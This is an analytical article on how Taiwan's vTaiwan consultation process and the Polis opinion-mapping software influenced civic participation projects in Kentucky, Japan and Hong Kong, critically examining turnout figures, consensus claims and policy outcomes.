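# The influence of vTaiwan and g0v on deliberative democracy projects abroad

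## What Taiwan built and how it became known abroad, 2012 to 2018

vTaiwan is a public consultation process in Taiwan that joins online opinion gathering to broadcast meetings between citizens, companies and government officials. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero") started it in December 2014. g0v is a civic-tech community: its members write software and collect data, mostly unpaid, to improve government and public participation. The process is one of many experiments in deliberative democracy, which asks citizens to weigh a policy together before anyone decides it. Its best-known tool is Polis, an American program that sorts people into groups by how they vote on each other's opinions. Projects in Kentucky, Japan and Hong Kong, and one by the AI company Anthropic, have since used the software, cited Taiwan's example or borrowed parts of the process.

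### From a protest to a minister's request

g0v grew out of annoyance with official communication. In October 2012, as European Democracy Hub recounts, the government launched a website of real housing prices that kept crashing. Four programmers put up a better one with the same data, and the Ministry of the Interior then redesigned its own site so that they could no longer retrieve the data. A television advertisement that asked citizens to stand behind an economic plan, without explaining the plan, angered the same people. The community they formed built shadow versions of government sites, at the same web addresses but with a zero in place of the "o", according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.

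In spring 2014, students and activists in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days to stop a trade agreement with China. g0v members built the protest's communications network, while facilitators led policy discussions among the crowds outside. Liz Barry, who walked through the protest camp that April, later wrote in *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016) that politicians became receptive because the government had lost its credibility to protesters who had demonstrated democracy better than it had.

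That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister who coordinated technology policy across ministries, came to a g0v hackathon, an event where volunteers build software together. She asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. According to Barry, she offered in return to make the popular will expressed on the platform binding on the government's decisions.

The volunteers had a first version running within weeks on an ordinary web forum where each ministry had an account and promised to answer within seven days. Their first topic, a law on closely held companies, opened for consultation on 1 February 2015 and had an agreed text three months later. About 200 suggestions came in, and about 20 people contributed face to face. But the forum needed three full-time volunteer moderators, and Barry reported that it typically reached only tens of people.

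Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had used Polis to break a deadlock among organisers of open-source conferences. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, gave vTaiwan a reason to adopt Polis. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, said in a talk that the existing process did not work for Uber because the process drew its legitimacy from all the domestic stakeholders showing up and agreeing on a working group.

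### What a participant does on Polis

Colin Megill and a few friends created Polis in Seattle after the Occupy Wall Street protests and the Arab Spring. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written by the software's makers, dates its first development to 2012, more than two years before vTaiwan began.

The convener, who organises the conversation, writes a question and can add seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write their own statements, which everyone else can vote on unless a moderator removes them.

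Participants cannot reply to one another's statements. If they dislike a statement, they can only vote against it or write a better one. Tang told MIT Technology Review that the lack of replies drastically reduces trolls' motivation (Chris Horton, *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018).

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses the votes to draw a map that places people who voted alike close together, and it automatically identifies opinion groups on that map. It also identifies the statements that divide the groups and those that have support in all of them, using a score called group-informed consensus. Because Polis does not use the text of the statements for any of this, it worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation, as Small and colleagues point out, and a convener could use it just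 as easily in any other language.

### The Uber consultation, step by step

The fullest English description of the process is *vTaiwan* (2018), by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and two others. It presents the process as a way to reach "rough consensus" on national issues and to craft digital legislation, with Uber as the case study. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

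**Proposal.** A ministry or a group of citizens brings an issue. Several government bodies brought the Uber case, according to *Trailblazers of digital participation* by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Uber had entered Taiwan in 2013 and come into conflict with the taxi trade. g0v facilitators defined the topic and invited Uber drivers, taxi firms and officials. The organisers also published background documents, which Jaclyn Tsai considered essential because, she said, people could only have a real discussion if they had seen the same data as the minister.

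**Opinion.** The organisers used Polis to ask whether UberX, Uber's service with private cars, needed to obey the same laws as taxi and rental companies. A moderator began entering seed statements on 30 June 2015, official voting started on 15 July, and the survey ran for about four weeks. The organisers recruited participants through stakeholder groups and paid Facebook posts.

Published counts of turnout differ by a factor of more than two. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?*, which uses the daily voting data, gives 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 people, of whom 100 wrote statements. After moderation and the removal of everyone who had voted fewer than seven times, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Shareable reports 3,000 participants, g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* more than 4,000 and Bertelsmann Stiftung more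 than 4,500. The lower numbers are safer to use because they come from people who handled the data. The higher ones may include visitors who looked but did not vote.

Participants split into two opinion groups, and the group against Uber was about twice as large as the group for it. Almost all participants still approved seven statements, including calls for a fair regulatory regime and for drivers to be free to join several fleets. Horton attributes this agreement to the participants, who wrote and refined statements to attract votes from the other side.

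Moats and Tseng published data that complicate that account. Two weeks before official voting, the moderator entered seed statements that included one on insurance for Uber drivers and one on letting drivers work for different companies. At least two themes of the consensus therefore came from the organisers, though participants still had to endorse them.

Moats and Tseng also object that the question invited a yes or no answer, which may have encouraged participants to form two camps. The software showed four groups on the first official day, three on the second and two on the third, although many statements drew support from both of the final groups. Another of their objections is that the moderator deleted or reworded statements that were long or mixed several opinions. Several of the deleted statements accused the government of failing to enforce existing law against Uber. Small and colleagues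 defend moderation as a way to save participants' time, but concede that it can introduce bias.

**Reflection.** The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a broadcast meeting on 27 August 2015. In the transcript, archive.tw's *UberX consultation on private vehicle* (2015), officials from the transport and finance ministries introduce themselves, some at their first meeting of this kind. The transcript also confirms that the meeting took place in 2015, not 2018 as some later papers state. Tang, who helped moderate, counted 1,875 attendees, most of whom must have been watching online.

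In about two hours the parties made concrete offers. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms. The largest taxi company promised better service in exchange for prices that vary with demand.

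**Legislation.** Officials turn the agreed points into a draft rule or bill. Barry writes that the government promises either to act on each point of consensus or to explain why it is not yet feasible. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points on Uber. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and app-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut existing meter fares. Their apps would have to show the driver's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings.

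The dispute continued. Shareable reported that fines for Uber drivers had recently gone up and that relations between the company and the government remained tense. In a later talk, Tang said that Uber was operating as a registered taxi fleet and that ordinary taxis could use surge pricing. This arrangement is close to what the meeting had discussed, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the consultation and how much from the fines.

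### The record and the promise

vTaiwan supplied its own success rate. Its project page counted 26 cases by the end of February 2018 and stated that 80 percent had led to "some decisive government action". Most foreign accounts repeat those two figures, and some inflate them: Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write of 26 pieces of legislation, when 80 percent of 26 cases is about 21, and an "action" need not be a law.

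Horton's article gives no source for its figure of 200,000 participants. The figure probably includes people who watched the broadcasts, since it is implausibly high for people who voted on Polis. Barry put the average at about 1,000 people per issue for vTaiwan and a related talk show combined, which makes about 26,000 over 26 issues. She also gave a figure of about 20,000 viewers per issue for the broadcasts.

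Critics complained that the results did not bind the government and that the government was losing interest. The first complaint is correct. Jaclyn Tsai had originally offered binding consultation, but in practice the government promised only to act on the results or explain why it had not, and keeping that promise depended on goodwill. The Chinese introduction to the Uber poll, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), promised even less, only that the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open the next stage.

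From March 2016, for example, about 450 citizens took part in a consultation on online alcohol sales, and by late April the government had put their suggestions into a bill. The new administration that took office in May withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth".

The evidence that use of vTaiwan declined is also fairly strong. In July 2016 the new premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan's. Two years later Karen Yu, a legislator of the governing party, told Horton that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death". vTaiwan's own count rose only from 26 cases in early 2018 to "more than 28" in December 2023.

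Bertelsmann Stiftung observed in 2022 that the government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and that the process was now used mainly for digital topics. Officials had put more effort into Join, a government-run petition site where participating agencies must answer any proposal with 5,000 supporters. Join had nearly five million users by 2018. vTaiwan survived as a volunteer project, and in December 2024 held a roundtable on AI law with the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses.

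### How foreign readers heard of it

News of vTaiwan spread abroad soon after its successes, mostly through people close to the project. Frenkiel (2016), in *Civic Hacking and our Political Future*, interviewed Tang for French and English readers in February 2016. Tang spoke at an evening event in Paris a week later (transcript on archive.tw, 2016) and spoke about the Uber case at a European conference in May. The American site Civicist published Barry's article, which ParticipateDB's *vTaiwan* dates to 11 August 2016. Barry thanked Tang and Megill for their help and reported that academics working with the city of Rome and several American agencies were already interested in Polis.

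In April 2017, Tang gave a remote keynote to an international civic-tech conference (Tang, 2017, *A democracy of feelings*). Two months later, Tang and Barry presented lessons from Taiwan at the Personal Democracy Forum in New York (notes on archive.tw, 2017). Horton's article came out in August 2018. That September, Tang returned to New York for an event transcribed in *Conversation at New York University* (archive.tw, 2018).

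Only Horton gave the critics much room, and even his headline called the system "simple but ingenious". Some details became less clear as the story spread. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, a page by the organisation behind Polis, calls Uber the first test of vTaiwan, though Barry lists it as the twelfth topic. The page also names a government unit as the operator, whereas Horton found g0v volunteers in charge. An organiser abroad who relied on the page could easily miss how much of the work was done by a community outside government.

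### Tracing the influence

A later project that runs Polis has not necessarily learned anything from Taiwan. The software is American and older than vTaiwan, and by 2016 its code was open to anyone. (Taiwan did leave some mark on the program itself, since its makers spent years adjusting it together with the vTaiwan team.) Three questions help to separate Taiwanese influence from the spread of a useful tool:

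- Did the project use Polis?
- Did its organisers credit Taiwan?
- Which steps of the vTaiwan process did they copy?

When organisers abroad credit Taiwan, they show that they knew of its example, but citing a famous precedent is easy. Copied steps are better evidence of influence, especially those that software doesn't provide: publishing shared facts before the vote, broadcasting a meeting between officials and the affected parties, and having the government promise in advance to act on each point of consensus or explain why it will not.

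## Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2018 and from 2025 to 2026

Bowling Green, a city of about 75,000 people an hour's drive from Nashville, has used Polis twice. A newspaper and a university institute ran the first exercise in 2018. The county government ran the second in 2025, with software and money from Google. Sam Ford, a local media consultant, helped organise both.

### The Civic Assembly, 2018

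In February 2018 the Bowling Green Daily News and the American Assembly, a public policy institute at Columbia University, opened a Polis conversation on the newspaper's website. Ford called it a test of whether people would take part at all. Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018) reported six months later that 2,026 people had cast 225,460 votes on 609 statements, and that 403 of the participants had written statements. The newspaper said voting lasted 11 days, but other accounts from the organisers give one week, from 4 to 10 February, or two weeks. The organisers may have kept the vote open past its planned end.

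Only 2 to 3 percent of respondents disagreed with statements about better traffic flow or more competitive cable prices. Joe Karaganis, vice president of the American Assembly, concluded that people had mostly wanted to talk about things they agreed on. Tang later cited the exercise in a talk, saying that participants fell into two partisan clusters but agreed on broadband and on adding art to science teaching.

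The votes set the agenda for a town hall on 22 February, where elected officials and community leaders responded to the concerns. A smaller workshop the next day put participants in touch with civic groups working on the same issues.

No public body had commissioned any of this, and the organisers' accounts mention no promise to act on it. That August, Karaganis said that if he were a politician, he would focus on the topics with the most agreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* claims that residents used the results to hold officials accountable, but it names no official and no decision. The documented results are a report in May 2018 and some further events by the newspaper. In February 2020, the American Assembly repeated the format in Louisville with the radio station WFPL, holding 12 days of voting and a series of community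 conversations.

Fearless Cities' *Listening at scale*, the programme entry for a conference session on 28 July 2018, says that the Civic Assembly "is based on the vTaiwan open consultation model". Karaganis presented it with Darshana Narayanan and Christopher Small of Polis. The session took place before MIT Technology Review published its article on vTaiwan, so the assembly's organisers learned about the model from a source closer to it, most likely the Polis team.

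The organizers also copied a step that the software does not provide, using the votes as the agenda for a public meeting with officials. But that meeting had less to settle than the one in Taiwan's Uber consultation, where a ministry needed to write a rule and companies could offer concessions in return for one they could accept. Bowling Green residents had raised issues ranging from traffic to marijuana, and there was no draft to revise at the town hall.

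### What Could BG Be?, 2025

Doug Gorman, a Republican, took office at the start of 2023 as judge executive, the elected head of Warren County's government. The county includes Bowling Green and has about 150,000 residents. The local chamber of commerce projects 233,000 by 2050.

Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026) describes how the county prepared for this growth. In summer 2023, more than 40 local leaders attended a one-day workshop on what the area might look like at twice its size, using "civic imagination" methods from the University of Southern California. InnoEngine, a consultancy Ford co-founded, expanded the group to about 100 people in 2024. They formed eight volunteer groups: economic development, housing, infrastructure, public health, quality of life, storytelling, talent development and tourism. PBS reported that Gorman wanted these leaders to contact four or five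 people each, which would have brought in 500 at most.

The online conversation, What Could BG Be?, reached far more people. It opened in February 2025 and ran for 33 days, according to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. The organisers asked one open question about what people wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. Participants answered anonymously, in several languages, and voted on each other's ideas in Polis.

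Narayanan also worked on this project and described it in Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*. (Her article dates the vote to March 2024, but local headlines from the time show it was 2025.) Google provided funding. Volunteers took iPads to soup kitchens, rural diners and flea markets, and talked to people queueing for driving licences and to worshippers at the Islamic Center. The Daily News produced a mock issue from the year 2050, which volunteers delivered at 5 a.m. Gorman went on television and radio and promised that elected officials would listen.

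Volunteers also screened the submitted ideas. The published counts are of "unique" ideas, so the screeners presumably removed duplicates. Screening carries the same risk of bias as moderating the Uber conversation did.

The result was 3,940 ideas and more than a million votes, too many for the volunteer groups to read and sort unaided. Ford told StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* that when consultations succeed, the results become "so daunting to make sense of". Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops technology for social problems, had a program for this called Sensemaker, which used Google's language model Gemini to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. It then ranked the ideas by whether voters agreed, disagreed or were split, and wrote summaries and a first draft of the report. InnoEngine and the design firm Polygraph turned the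 findings into a public website, which officials presented on 15 April 2025.

Sensemaker had no part in the voting. It could put an idea under the wrong heading or summarise it badly, but these errors did not change the count of votes for and against.

Google's flattering figures about the project come from surveys. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, a customer story on the company's own site, credits Sensemaker with saving 28 days of work on average. Gizmodo traced this number to a Jigsaw survey of local leaders, so it is an estimate by the company's partners rather than a measured time. Google also reports that 83 percent of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but does not say how many people it surveyed. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the exercise the largest town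 hall in United States history, and Google Cloud calls it "one of the largest", although participants on Polis cannot reply to each other as they could at a town hall.

### What 80 percent agreement means

The most quoted finding is that 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas, or 60 percent, had at least 80 percent agreement. Gizmodo reported these as ideas that 80 percent of "the respondents" could agree on, which is wrong because hardly anyone saw more than a small part of the list.

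| | Civic Assembly, 2018 | What Could BG Be?, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,026 | 7,890 |
| Statements or ideas | 609 | 3,940 |
| Votes | 225,460 | over 1,000,000 |
| Votes per participant | 111 | about 130 |
| Share of the list that an average participant voted on | 18% | about 3% |
| Average votes per statement | 370 | about 250 |

An idea with 80 percent agreement therefore had the support of about 200 of the roughly 250 people who voted on it. These voters were volunteers who happened to be shown the idea, whereas 250 people chosen at random would have been a decent sample.

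The larger exercise also gave Polis fewer shared votes from which to form opinion groups. If Polis had shown statements at random, two average participants would have both voted on about 20 of the same statements in 2018, but only about four in 2025. Polis does not choose statements at random, so the real overlap was probably higher, but the 2025 groups are still based on less evidence.

An idea can win 80 percent of the overall vote without reaching group-informed consensus, the Polis score that requires support in every opinion group. If one group casts 85 percent of the votes on an idea, it can pass the 80 percent mark even if everyone in the other group rejects it.

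The question encouraged agreement because people were listing things they would like to have in 2050, and few will vote against more medical specialists or a restored historic building when no cost is stated. When planners reviewed the votes again in 2026, they found that support was more mixed for transport projects that needed large tax increases or took space from cars. People widely agreed on the need for affordable housing, but much less on rent regulation or other ways to provide it.

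Narayanan reports that residents also disagreed openly and sharply about LGBTQ rights, immigration and who the town was for. She says Bowling Green will have to deal with these issues outside Polis. Gizmodo's summary that residents agree "on almost everything" leaves this out. Ford's reply to people who look first for disagreements is that there is plenty of work to do on the things people agree on. That is a fair defence of starting with them, but a county that has to decide where to allow apartments will get to the divisive questions quickly.

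Estimates of turnout depend on the population used. In the Washington Examiner's *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work*, Gorman and Jigsaw's head, Yasmin Green, wrote that one in ten residents joined in. That is about right for the city's population, but the exercise covered the whole county, and for its 150,000 residents the figure is about one in twenty. Even that is slightly too high, because the site was also open to people who only worked or spent time in the county, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents’ ideas*.

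One in twenty is still a lot for a local consultation. NACo's *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, published by the national association of counties, reports that fewer than 200 people usually attend Warren County's public meetings. (Gorman has elsewhere put the number at 23, and at eight.)

Gizmodo raised the concern that data breaches could expose people's political opinions, but noted the site's assurance that it captured no personal information and stored no demographic data. This protects privacy, but without ages, incomes or neighbourhoods, nobody can check whether the 7,890 participants resembled the county's population. The organisers used soup kitchens and flea markets to try to reach people who skip public meetings, but they cannot show how many of those people voted.

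### From the ideas to nine priorities

During 2025 the eight groups reviewed the public's ideas, combined them with their own brainstorming and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine merged these with guidance from a steering committee of county, city, planning and business representatives. On 30 April 2026 the organisers presented nine priorities to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body:

1. a shared story about the region
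2. attracting new types of talent
3. support for start-ups and other growing companies
4. learning from early childhood through adulthood
5. career pathways, including for refugees and people with criminal records
6. land use, housing and infrastructure
7. quality of life, with riverfront development, music venues and a larger convention centre
8. health and wellness
9. five-year plans to carry out the rest

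Many details in the priorities match ideas that were popular with voters. Voters almost unanimously supported bringing in medical specialists so that patients would not have to drive to Nashville, and the eighth priority includes recruiting them. Voters also wanted to preserve historic buildings and reuse empty shops, and the sixth priority includes zoning for historic areas and a list of vacant buildings for investors to convert.

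The headings, however, follow the subjects of the eight groups, which existed before anyone voted. The first priority corresponds to the storytelling group, the second and third to economic development, the fourth and fifth to talent development, and so on. Housing had its own group but became part of the sixth priority. The document has no vote totals next to its recommendations, so a resident cannot tell which came from the public and which from a committee.

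A second analysis of the same votes makes the gaps easier to see. According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), commission staff and InnoEngine re-sorted all the votes into the categories of the county's comprehensive plan. They also added a consensus index, which measures whether support is spread across opinion groups and is therefore closer to what Polis was built to measure. Traffic congestion was among the most immediate concerns, and walkability was among the clearest priorities.

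The April document mentions neither congestion nor sidewalks, although traffic was already among the topics residents agreed on most in 2018. Its transport measures are shuttles for shift workers, greenways and other alternatives to the car. Residents also liked help for small businesses and start-ups, but they only mildly supported general statements about technology and disliked the idea of branding the city an "AI capital". The document does not use that label, though two of its nine priorities concern new industries and their founders.

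The votes seem to have shaped the contents of the plan more than its agenda. For example, NACo reports that the county had held numerous planning sessions on the riverfront before the vote and is now moving "full steam ahead". The vote gave officials an argument for a project they already wanted, and Gorman told Google that the data had helped him open talks with the federal government about funding. An amphitheatre for outdoor concerts is more likely to be a new result of the vote, since the county began to explore it because of the feedback.

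Ben Peterson, who heads the planning commission, similarly told Narayanan that hearing from the wider community gave officials "the confidence for having the right conversations". Gorman has said that the county lacks the money and staff to carry out every idea.

All nine priorities are recommendations. The comprehensive plan will matter more because it guides zoning and public investment. The commission expects to finish it by the end of 2027, and scheduled face-to-face meetings and online surveys from August to December 2026 on draft goals. The 2025 votes have therefore not yet produced a land-use rule.

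### How much of it came from Taiwan

Warren County credits the method of BG 2050 to the University of Southern California. Tang's name appears in the county's document only in the list of articles and talks. Taiwanese influence on the second exercise came through Jigsaw and the people behind Polis.

Direct evidence of Tang's influence on Jigsaw comes from Green's visit in October 2023 to Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister. The ministry published the transcript as *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*. Green recalled that Tang had spoken to her team around 2018 and that the talk "really rocked everyone's world". One of Jigsaw's most popular products was a tool that rates how toxic a comment is, so that moderators can remove it. Green said this felt like tweaking something that did not work very well. She was drawn to constraining a conversation from the start, and gave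 vTaiwan as her example. Later in the meeting she said of Tang's approach, "I think that's where Jigsaw should go."

Some of this warmth was surely courtesy towards a host, but she appears to have meant it, since within a year and a half Jigsaw had a program for analysing this kind of conversation and had tried it on a whole county.

Tang's own part in the project is less clear. Fast Company's *Audrey Tang Wants to Save Democracy with ‘Pro-social’ Media* (2025), by Jessica Klein, reports that Tang "advised the project" and even credits Tang with it. Tang has said that "we worked with the people there", in a talk that put the town's population at about 10,000. The county's lists of leaders, committee members and collaborators do not include Tang. All of this would be consistent with Tang having advised Jigsaw or the Polis team. In any case, Klein gives Tang too much credit, since Gorman had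 begun planning in 2023 and Ford had run a Polis exercise in the same town in 2018. In *Interview with Aleenah* (2025), held on 4 February, Tang already spoke of Polis having been tested in Bowling Green, almost certainly meaning the Civic Assembly.

Narayanan is the most visible personal link to vTaiwan. She presented the 2018 exercise as an offshoot of it and then worked on the 2025 one. In Vital City, she recommends the approach to New York's mayor and writes that Taiwan's government "went on to implement" the recommendations of a consultation on online alcohol sales, but the bill on those sales never became law.

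The 2025 project lacked most of the steps that surround the software in vTaiwan. Accounts of it don't mention a common set of facts for participants to read before voting; the mock newspaper was meant to help them imagine the future instead. The project also had no broadcast meeting where officials and affected parties went through the points of agreement. Invited leaders did this in monthly groups, which included people with a direct stake, such as builders, utility managers and the city's housing authority. These groups wrote recommendations but did not bargain over a rule in public.

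Gorman's promise to listen was also weaker than the Taiwanese promise to act or explain, under which someone would have had to explain why congestion and sidewalks were missing in April 2026. The Civic Assembly of 2018 had no government backing, but its public town hall kept it closer to the Taiwanese sequence than the government-backed project of 2025, which dropped the town hall.

Jigsaw has since moved away from the Polis format. Bowling Green inspired its next project, "We the People", according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. In September 2025 Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, asked more than 2,400 Americans from all 435 congressional districts what freedom and equality meant to them. According to *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026), participants gave their own views, then reflected on those of others,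 and finally checked the result. The paper describes the answers as richer than those from tools that collect single short comments, as Polis does. This time the aim was to understand public opinion, and no government was expecting the results.

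## Japan, Hong Kong and the wider use of Polis, 2019 to 2026

Taiwan's example reached Bowling Green through a few Americans who had worked on Polis or met Tang. The contact was more direct in East Asia. A group in Hong Kong modelled itself on g0v and adopted its name. Code for Japan, the country's most prominent civic-tech organisation, has run hackathons with g0v since 2019, but the participation platform it recommends to Japanese cities comes from Barcelona.

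### Code for Japan and Facing the Ocean

Civic-tech groups spread across Japan after the earthquake of March 2011, when volunteers built apps and organised public data for local governments. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024), a study for Taiwan's digital ministry, reports that Code for Japan's network had 67 active local groups by 2024. A core team of about 20 people runs Code for Japan, and contracts with public bodies are its main source of income.

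Code for Japan, Tokyo's metropolitan government and 315 citizens built the city's Covid-19 information site together. According to g0v's *4-1 Japan*, anyone could propose changes to the code, and Code for Japan's members reviewed them. The government was a partner in this project, whereas g0v's founders had started by building better versions of government sites without asking.

Robbins's *Hackers facing the ocean* traces the hackathons with g0v, called Facing the Ocean, to a dinner where activists from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea agreed that all their governments were prone to recklessness and jokingly planned a "Stupid Government Partnership". The event they held instead has no fixed programme, and participants form teams on the spot. Digital Democracy Team's *Digital Democracy in Taiwan* (2025) names Code for Korea as a co-host since 2019, but that group only started in February 2020.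 Robbins names NullFull, an older Korean group, as the co-host in 2020.

The joint projects have had modest results. Participants at the first event started "Herstory of East Asia", a database of women's history in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In 2020 the groups worked on tools for remote schooling, although the Taiwanese members found it hard to explain what their own schools needed. Many participants said at the December 2020 meeting that differences in working habits had slowed them down and that the pandemic had made things worse.

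In 2025 the organisers added a first exchange session for civil servants from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Like vTaiwan, the session brought officials and volunteers together, but to compare experiences rather than to negotiate a rule.

### Why Japanese cities got Decidim

Decidim is an open-source website that cities can use to collect proposals from residents and host discussions about them. Higashi Kenjiro began promoting it for Code for Japan in 2020, and by 2024 Japan had about 30 Decidim projects. Liu and Chiang say it appeals to Japanese cities because they have to organise their own digital services while their staff numbers are falling. Even Yosano, which Liu and Chiang describe as a village of 500 people, can afford an open-source platform, and elderly residents there use it as their public forum.

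Polis is open source too, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Decidim probably better suits a city that wants a permanent site where residents can discuss one proposal after another. A Polis conversation typically closes after a week or two, and participants can't reply to each other's statements.

Kakogawa, a city in Hyogo Prefecture, opened the first Japanese Decidim site in October 2020. The city drew up a "smart city" plan in March 2021 after collecting opinions on the site, and it publishes its progress on the plan. It later asked residents about redeveloping the area around its main station. Young people made up nearly 40 percent of participants, and a bicycle-sharing service they had recommended started in 2024.

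Higashi also encouraged local partners to hold in-person meetings. He told Liu and Chiang that asking young people for ideas without giving them facts and context was "short-sighted". Tsai had made a similar point about shared information in Taiwan. Kakogawa's process included facts, meetings and a public record of what the city did next, which brought it closer to vTaiwan's sequence than Bowling Green came in 2025.

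There is little reason to think that Kakogawa copied any of this from Taiwan, however. Liu and Chiang are g0v contributors and had good reason to point out a debt to vTaiwan, but their account of Decidim in Japan never mentions it. Code for Japan's members gave g0v a local explanation for Kakogawa's success: a city official, not the mayor, had brought the volunteers in, which made communication easier.

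### Polis and "broad listening" in Japan

Taiwan had a clearer influence on a circle of Japanese engineers interested in "broad listening". The phrase means the reverse of "broadcasting", with one politician or institution taking in what thousands of people have to say. Nishio (2024), in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio*, says he became interested in it after Plurality Tokyo, an event in April 2023, and spoke about Polis at study groups that May and June. ("Plurality" is the name Tang and the economist Glen Weyl use for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, and the title of their book.) In December Tang presented another program at an event in Seoul, and Nishio learned by asking that it was Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute.

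Talk to the City turns a table of written comments into a map on a web page. A language model splits the comments into separate opinions, and a second program groups these by topic, according to Nishio's *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*. In May 2024, Nishio tried it on public comments about AI and copyright that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected, and extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people.

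Nobody votes in this process. The map groups texts by subject, whereas Polis groups people. If 50 people write in with the same demand, the map will show it, but not whether everyone else could accept it. Sensemaker also used a language model in Kentucky, but it had a million votes to work with. Japanese engineers took from Tang the aim of listening to large numbers of people, but left out the part of Polis that measures agreement.

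Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old AI engineer and author, used Talk to the City when he ran for governor of Tokyo in summer 2024. Voters could send him ideas or phone an AI copy of his voice, and an animated version of him answered questions on YouTube around the clock. Nishio's *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (the title misreads Anno's surname) reproduces his announcement. Anno promised to publish all his campaign software after the election, and wanted to use Japan's identity cards to give each person one vote on policy questions.

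Tang has given two accounts of how Anno decided to run. In one, Anno made the decision after Tang spoke to him online, and in the other, after reading *Plurality*. Both could be true, but both come from Tang, who has an interest in the story.

*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that Anno won more than 150,000 votes without a party or money for advertising. Yuriko Koike, the sitting governor, won the election. According to Tang, Koike was impressed enough to bring Anno in as an adviser on broad listening. In 2025 Anno founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), and that July he won a seat in the upper house of parliament.

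Anno gained influence, but the people who sent in ideas had no right to an answer. A candidate who practises broad listening can adopt the suggestions he likes and ignore the rest. In Taiwan, the promise to act or explain limited this freedom, at least formally.

Polis itself remained in use in Japan on a small scale. Researchers have found vote records from six sizeable Japanese conversations, but these records do not show what officials did with the results. In 2026 developers published Polis Japan, a Japanese front end for the original software.

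### Hong Kong

g0vhk took both its name and its purpose from Taiwan. In the group's own description, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *g0v Hong Kong*, it credits g0v as its inspiration and says that it wants to extend citizens' right to know through open data. Wong Ho-wa, a data scientist, founded it in 2016. That year the group built a site that collected the attendance, speeches and votes of Hong Kong's legislators.

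g0vhk (2018) announced its first hackathon for that June, with legislators' records and waiting times in hospital emergency rooms among the topics. For the district elections of 2019, members published voter guides on a site called Vote4.hk. In January 2020 Wong and two colleagues from that project started a Covid-19 dashboard, which drew 400,000 page views a day at its peak and relied on about 20 volunteers.

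There is little documentation of g0vhk, and none of it shows a consultation like vTaiwan's. The group copied g0v's earlier work, in which volunteers made government information easier to use. vTaiwan had become possible only after a minister asked for it and ministries agreed to answer. Hong Kong's volunteers were still struggling to get usable data. Wong complained that officials posted scanned images of documents and considered their duty done.

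China's legislature passed the National Security Law for Hong Kong in 2020. *Internet Censorship and Digital Surveillance Under Hong Kong's National Security Law* (Pak, 2024) describes how the city's autonomy has eroded since. Wong was standing for the city's legislature that summer and warned that the law threatened internet freedom. The government postponed the election. In January 2021, during mass arrests of people who had taken part in the opposition's primaries, police searched his home and office but did not arrest him. He announced in June that g0vhk would disband because the political climate had changed.

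The government's data portal continued to grow, from 3,300 datasets in December 2018 to about 5,130 in January 2023, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *E-government initiatives and applications in selected places* (2023). But the community that had turned such data into voter guides no longer existed. g0v's *4-1 Regional Diversity and Variations in East and South Asia*, a handbook chapter that draws on meetings in 2023, still counts Hong Kong as part of Facing the Ocean but describes no group there. In the same chapter, respondents from mainland China say that civic-tech volunteers can only work discreetly on one project at a time, finish it quickly and disperse.

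### What 119 Polis conversations have in common

Most uses of Polis attract far less attention than Taiwan's or Kentucky's. For *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) searched the web for published vote records and found usable data from 271 conversations. He then left out those with fewer than 100 voters, no clear voting period or suspicious data, and analysed the remaining 119.

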